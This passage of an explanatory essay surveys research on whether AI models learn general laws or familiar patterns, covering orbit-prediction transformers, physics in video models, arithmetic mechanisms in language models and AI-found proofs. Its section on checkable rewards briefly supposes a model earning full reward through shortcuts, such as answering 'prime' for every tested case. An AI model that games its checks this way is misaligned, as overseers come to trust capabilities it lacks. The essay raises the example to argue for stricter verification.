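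The resulting model still didn't represent forces well. When it was given up to 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When it was given only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough because a force determines how velocity changes. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

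2 · (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² · (acceleration).

Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), where its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives

(2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199),

which is the right position to three decimals. Leaving out the acceleration would put the planet at (1.020, 0.199). A model that sees only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, so it has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration.

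This makes the result less surprising. The short context depends on prior knowledge about mechanics, and it works only because GM was the same for every orbit. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars had different masses, so a model would need at least three positions to infer how strongly a star pulls.

The experiment is good evidence that data alone don't determine which relation a model learns, because the orbits were the same in both cases and only the context length changed. More undisturbed orbits would probably not have favoured Newton's law, because ellipses fit all of them. A developer could instead add orbits with engine burns, for which the two rules give different predictions, but neither team's data included any.

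The model that fitted ellipses also predicted future positions more accurately, because using many past positions averages out noise. Choosing a model by its prediction error on such orbits would therefore favour the less general rule. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would do better in radically new situations.

### Simple mechanics in video

This task is harder for video models, because they have to work out positions and speeds from pixels. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used a simulator to make videos of coloured balls moving at a constant speed, colliding, or falling along a curve. They trained models with 22 to 310 million parameters from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos of each type of motion. They then gave each model the first three frames of a new video, had it generate the rest, and measured the balls'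 velocities in the generated frames.

For balls moving at a constant speed, the largest of these models had an average velocity error of 0.012 within the training range of sizes and speeds, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. Adding training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

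Scaling helped much more with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues chose four of eight kinds of object for each scene, which gives 70 possible combinations, and kept ten of these for testing. The share of the model's test videos that were physically implausible fell from 67% to 10% as the training set grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos. But the larger set also covered 60 combinations instead of 6, so variety was probably at least as important as quantity.

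Outside the training range, the models often imitated the most similar training example. A model that had seen only fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball reverse direction for no physical reason. When all the training videos showed red balls or blue squares, a model given a red square could turn it into a ball. When features conflicted in this way, the models relied most on colour, followed by size, velocity and shape. Colour was a spurious clue to shape here, and the models' reliance on it fits the earlier evidence that networks prefer simple features.

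Commercial and research models trained on real footage also did poorly at the time. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 scenes, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and had eight models continue them. The best model scored 29.5%, on a scale where two recordings of the same event would score 100%. A model's score had no clear relation to how realistic its videos looked.

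### Physical information inside a video model

A model can encode a physical quantity internally without using it correctly when it generates a video. It can also generate correct motion under familiar conditions but fail to extrapolate to unfamiliar ones. Encoding, generation and extrapolation therefore need separate tests.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested what video diffusion models encode. These models generate a video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers ran this process backwards on existing clips, some of which showed impossible events, such as an object vanishing. They then trained linear probes on the models' internal activity to tell the possible clips from the impossible ones.

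On two benchmarks, the probes averaged about 81% accuracy for Wan, the best of three models, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict rather than generate video, reached about 71%. Probes on the compressed video that the diffusion models receive as input did no better than chance, so the models must have made the information easier to read. Other probes recovered a ball's starting position and speed in Kang and colleagues' falling scenes with an R² of 0.88 or more.

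These results don't show that the models have learned a law of motion. The model had the whole clip, so its activity could contain the ball's speed without any rule for how the speed changes. The probes worked best on the middle layers, but disturbing the early layers usually did more damage to the physical plausibility of Wan's generated videos. Esmati and colleagues didn't directly compare what a model encodes with what it generates for the same scene, because they took the evidence that such models generate physically wrong videos from earlier studies, including Kang and colleagues'.

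### A lamp in an earthquake

In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues measured generated motion more closely in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They adapted six pretrained video models to show a hanging lamp while an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The models learned from 5,206 simulated videos, and their training loss contained no term for physical laws.

At small angles, a lamp swings with a fixed period, and shaking near that frequency makes it swing widely. All six models reproduced this resonance, and five kept the lamp on the correct arc. At larger angles, the period grows. If Tₙ is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ the largest angle in radians, the period is

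T ≈ Tₙ · (1 + θ₀²/16).

With the smaller terms this formula leaves out, a 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° swing. The training videos contained little evidence of this effect because it accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, and only 1% of the two-second training segments had swings beyond 45°.

Five models still reproduced the longer period after receiving two seconds of a correct swing. To check whether the models had just copied the timing of those two seconds, the researchers replaced the clip with a swing whose period doesn't depend on its size. The generated period still grew with the angle almost as much as before.

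When the six models received only one picture of a lamp at 60°, most failed. Hunyuan's lamp stayed motionless in the air, and only Wan reproduced the longer period, in three of four runs. A single picture shows the lamp's position but not its velocity, so a model has to infer that the lamp starts at rest. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce a law and still generate wrong motion because it starts from the wrong state.

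The models also extrapolated to new lamp lengths. The training lengths were between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and the researchers tested lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. For three models, the timing of the swing always matched a length shorter than any in training for the short lamp, and longer than any in training for the long one. Wan's typical error in length was at most 6.3%, whereas imitating the nearest training length would have given an error of 14–17%. This is good evidence that the models weren't just imitating the nearest training case here, although the extrapolation was small. The period depends on the square root of the length, so the test periods were only 7–8% outside the training range.

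Pretraining seems to have made this possible. Two models trained from scratch on the same lamp videos had about half of Wan's error on validation cases, but they extrapolated lengths correctly in at most half of the tests that Wan always passed. When a picture showed three lamps, these models merged the lamps into one in the centre, where the lamp was in every training video. Kang and colleagues' models were also trained from scratch on one narrow kind of video, which may partly explain why they failed outside the training range.

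Brief events such as impacts remained difficult. One version of Wan also learned to generate videos of a block rocking on a shaking floor. A real block loses some speed each time it hits the floor, but the block in the videos lost only 31% of the correct amount.

### Asking for a different gravity

In the lamp study, gravity was the same in every video. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten video models respond when a prompt changes gravity, friction or an object's starting speed. It compared each generated video with simulations that used different values of these quantities, to find which value best explained the motion.

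The gravity in the generated videos had little relation to the gravity requested in the prompts. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct simulated videos. When a prompt asked MiniMax-H3 for the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², the objects moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s².

The researchers also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. For example, a fast book knocks a can onto a shelf and a slower one doesn't. A model that shows the same outcome in both scenes is right half the time but never gets both right. The best result was 42.1% of the pairs that could be judged, with prompts that partly described the expected outcomes. Without such descriptions, no model got more than 12.0% of the pairs right.

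Video models can produce the right kind of motion with the wrong constant. *PHYSWEEP* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) asked CogVideoX, an open model, to show objects falling under gravity between 5 and 15 m/s². The objects accelerated smoothly, as real ones do, but the rate depended on the random seed instead of the prompt. It was always about 11.4 m/s² with one seed and about 7.1 m/s² with another. This pattern matches neither imitation of the nearest training case nor a single default value. It was clear in five of the eight combinations of model and task that had enough usable videos. All three models in the study were older ones, and the scenes were very simple drawings.

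Language may be part of the problem, since few captions on the web state gravity in m/s². But when Khanbayov and Kurban gave one model frames whose motion implied the value of gravity, it didn't follow that value either.

*PhysResponse* reduced errors in gravity and speed by fine-tuning a version of Wan on simulated videos with different values of gravity, friction and speed. On four kinds of interaction that were not in this training set, the typical error in gravity fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version and prompt, and the error in speed fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%. These tests used familiar objects and ranges of values, so they show transfer to new interactions but not extrapolation to new values.

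### A test with the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test, as The Free Press Journal reported in "'It's Soon'" (October 2026). Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Astronomers in 1911 already knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's law predicts. A system could fit this by adding a small rotation to the ellipse, without finding a new law. General relativity explains the extra rotation and also predicts that the sun bends starlight about twice as much as Einstein had calculated in 1911. Astronomers measured this bending in 1919. A system that found the theory could predict the bending without any data on it, which would be much stronger evidence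 that it had learned a general law than another accurate orbit.

The developers would have to keep every later text out of the training data, because a single page of modern physics could reveal the answer. A success would also be easier to interpret than a failure. Most physicists in 1911 didn't find general relativity either, so a failure wouldn't show that the system couldn't learn simpler laws.

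## Whether language models learn rules or familiar patterns

Addition is a good test of what language models learn, because we know the rule and can check it on any input. A model that adds three-digit numbers correctly could be using any of these:

- **A memorised table** of the sums in its training text.
- **A set of heuristics**, each of which narrows down the answer. For 478 + 256, one might put the sum between 700 and 760, and another might give the last digit as 4. That leaves six candidates, from 704 to 754. A third heuristic gives the remainder after division by 7, which is 6, and only 734 fits.
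- **The carry rule** that children learn at school. It starts at the last digits with a carry of c = 0. At each position it adds the two digits and c, writes down the last digit of the result, and sets c to 1 if the result is at least 10 and to 0 otherwise.

| Input | Table | Heuristics | Carry rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum from the training data | Right | Usually right | Right |
| A new sum of the same length | No answer | Usually right | Right |
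| A sum with many more digits | No answer | Mostly wrong | Right |

High accuracy on new three-digit sums shows that a model isn't only looking up memorized answers, but not whether it uses heuristics or the carry rule. Longer sums can distinguish the two, especially ones like 99,999,999 + 1, where the carry passes through every digit. Failure on long sums is harder to interpret, since a model might apply each step correctly but lose track of which digit it is on.

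### An exact rule in a small network

Inspecting a network's internal computation can reveal more than its answers do. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) inspected a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*.

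The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the angles for a and b to get those of the angle for a + b.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the scores for all the frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

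One frequency isn't enough in practice. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, which scores 1. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores 1.4.

When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. This is strong evidence that the network used the rule. The rule developed gradually, well before accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Without such a penalty, the network didn't grok.

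The rule is exact for every input the network can receive, but there are only 113 numbers, so it can't be tested on longer sums. Other networks may also solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings changed the mechanism a network learned.

Researchers can also miss a rule by looking for it in the wrong form. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks that multiply modulo a prime turn multiplication into addition, much as logarithms do. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The networks had seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a messier method, but only a few frequencies mattered under a form of frequency analysis suited to multiplication.

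### Heuristics in larger models

General language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four such models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with a single token.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers plotted when each neuron was active and classed 91% of them as heuristics. One neuron, for instance, was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range more probable. No single neuron determined the answer, but together they favoured the right one.

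Switching off one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The developers of Pythia-6.9B published copies of the model from throughout its training. At every stage the researchers tested, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Unlike the small network, this model didn't replace an early method with an exact rule.

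There is good evidence that these neurons cause the answers, but it is less clear that they don't form a single algorithm. The researchers chose the types of heuristic themselves and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped with the expected pattern by more than 60%. An exact method can also use remainders and ranges, as in the 734 example. However, Llama3-8B made mistakes within this range of numbers that an exact method wouldn't make.

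The models also had little chance to use the carry rule. Each number up to 1,000 was a single token, so the digits weren't separate inputs, and the models had to answer without writing out any steps. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### Tests that change what is familiar

Other researchers have tested models' outputs by keeping the rule the same and making the problem less familiar. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) used simple ciphers such as rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". The rule is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

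GPT-4 may still have learned the rule to some extent. Suppose its decoding favours the right word over a similar one by 20 to 1. The right word then gets a probability of 95% if both words are equally common in such sentences, but only 20/(20 + 100), or 17%, if the wrong word is 100 times as common. People reading smudged handwriting also rely on familiar words. *Embers of Autoregression* calls it remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word can decode rot-13 at all.

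*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules, such as addition in base 9, where a carry happens at 9 instead of 10, so 45 + 36 is 82. GPT-4 usually passed a check that it understood the changed rules, but it and the other models still did substantially worse than under the normal rules. They mostly scored above chance, so they had some general ability. People who know the carry rule would probably make more mistakes in base 9 too, because they have had less practice with it.

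*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers to make 50 versions of the test. Accuracy generally fell when the numbers changed. Small drops are weak evidence that models rely on familiar patterns, because the score of a model that is right 90% of the time will vary by about 3 percentage points between sets of 100 questions by chance alone, and some of the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. A second test gives stronger evidence. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%, far more than chance could explain.

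Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) argues that these steps imitate reasoning in the training data. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment, then changed the task, the length of the problem or the format of the prompt. The models' reasoning broke down outside the training distribution. But these models had only the artificial data to draw on. Pretraining helped the video models in the lamp study extrapolate, and it may do the same for language models.

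All of these tests used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages no longer apply to the leading models. The recent mathematical proofs discussed below are hard to reconcile with the claim that written reasoning fails whenever a problem is unfamiliar. A model can still be more accurate on familiar problems than on unfamiliar ones, even if it solves both far more often than GPT-4 did.

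### Training on checkable answers

Training on text rewards a model for matching how often each answer appears, even when the most common answer is wrong, as in the earlier example of a website that repeatedly listed Berlin as the capital of France.

Developers can instead have a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x, and let r(x,y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then raises the average reward:

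the sum over all answers y of π(y|x) · r(x,y).

This is largest when the model always answers correctly, however rare the correct answer is in text.

How often an answer appears in text still affects whether the model finds it. If a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one reward in 1,000 attempts. If it gives the right answer once in a million, that chance is 0.1%, and the model will probably learn nothing from the problem.

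Checking only the final answer doesn't ensure that the model learns the general rule either. On three-digit sums, good heuristics can earn the same reward as the carry rule, just as running right earned the same reward as getting the coin in CoinRun. Checking every step of a proof is much stricter. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, so a model tested only on those cases could earn full reward by answering "prime" every time. But at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, or 41 × 41, so a checker that examines every step would reject any proof that the formula always gives a prime.

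Experiments on transfer give mixed results. In the agent study by Xi and colleagues, reinforcement learning helped a model far more in the environment it trained on than in others. In 2026, OpenAI gave a single model about 4,000 math problems, mostly with the same prompt. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model produced 722 manuscripts, using an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. They covered 90 of the 500 top open problems on one list. This is strong evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems across mathematics, but not that training on checkable answers was the cause, since a larger model or more computing per problem could also have helped.

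### Proofs that no text contained

The most famous of the new results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function of complex numbers, now called the zeta function, whose zeros determine how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of ½. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude.

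The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers then accepted it, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

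No one had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude can't have copied one. But in a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes choosing the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting. The argument is derived from one that Stepanov used for a related problem. Claude then supplied key steps, including finding the surprising length of a chain of transformations on which the proof depends.

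Mathematicians don't yet agree on how new the proof's ideas are. Terence Tao had said in March 2026 that such a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that at first glance the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version. James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of it is new theory.

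Even if every idea in the proof turns out to be familiar, the proof shows that a model can go far beyond its training text by combining familiar ideas. The rules of logic are invariant in the strictest sense because they apply to any statement, including one nobody has written before. An argument can therefore be very long and unusual and still be valid, as long as each step is valid. A video model that predicts each frame from the last has no such guarantee, and its errors accumulate.

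A second result contradicts what the experts themselves believed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two well-known hypotheses about how fast computers can solve certain problems:

- **3SUM** asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent. The new one takes about n^1.9992.
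- **All-pairs shortest paths** asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the first improvement would save less than 2% even if the new method had no overhead. The improvement still matters because researchers had used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard.

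An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm while working on a different task, verifying and improving some cryptographic constructions. It wrote 16 million tokens without human input. The central step multiplies an N × D table of numbers by a D × N table, where D is much smaller than N and only about N²/√D of the N² results are needed. Computing those one at a time takes about N² · √D steps, and computing them all takes slightly more than N². The new method adapts an algorithm Don Coppersmith published in 1982 but skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted results, which reduces the number of steps to about N²/D^0.063.

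Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success. They simplified and strengthened the model's algorithm, and a model later checked the main results in Lean.

This example shows that what is common in text can differ from what is true. Papers had treated the hypotheses as plausible for decades, so a model that only repeated the prevailing view would have called such an algorithm unlikely. The same papers also contained reductions, which are proofs that a fast method for one problem gives a fast method for another. Researchers had mostly used them to argue that problems were hard, but reductions hold whether the problems are hard or easy, so they remained valid when the belief about hardness turned out to be wrong. Combined with the new algorithm, they gave faster methods for both problems.

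### Where no checker exists

A proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid, but not that it helps anyone understand the result. Claude's plain-language description of the Riemann proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge chose not to release it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge also warned that a short summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, all from a group without Lean proofs.

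*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects the methods to work for anything that developers can conclusively test. These views are compatible because no program can conclusively test a wedding plan.

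Many tasks fall between the two because their tests work only under the conditions that produced the data. A theorem stays true everywhere, so a reward for proving it can't reinforce a relation that later changes, but a reward for predicting hospital records can. In the pneumonia example, such a reward would have reinforced the link between asthma and low risk.
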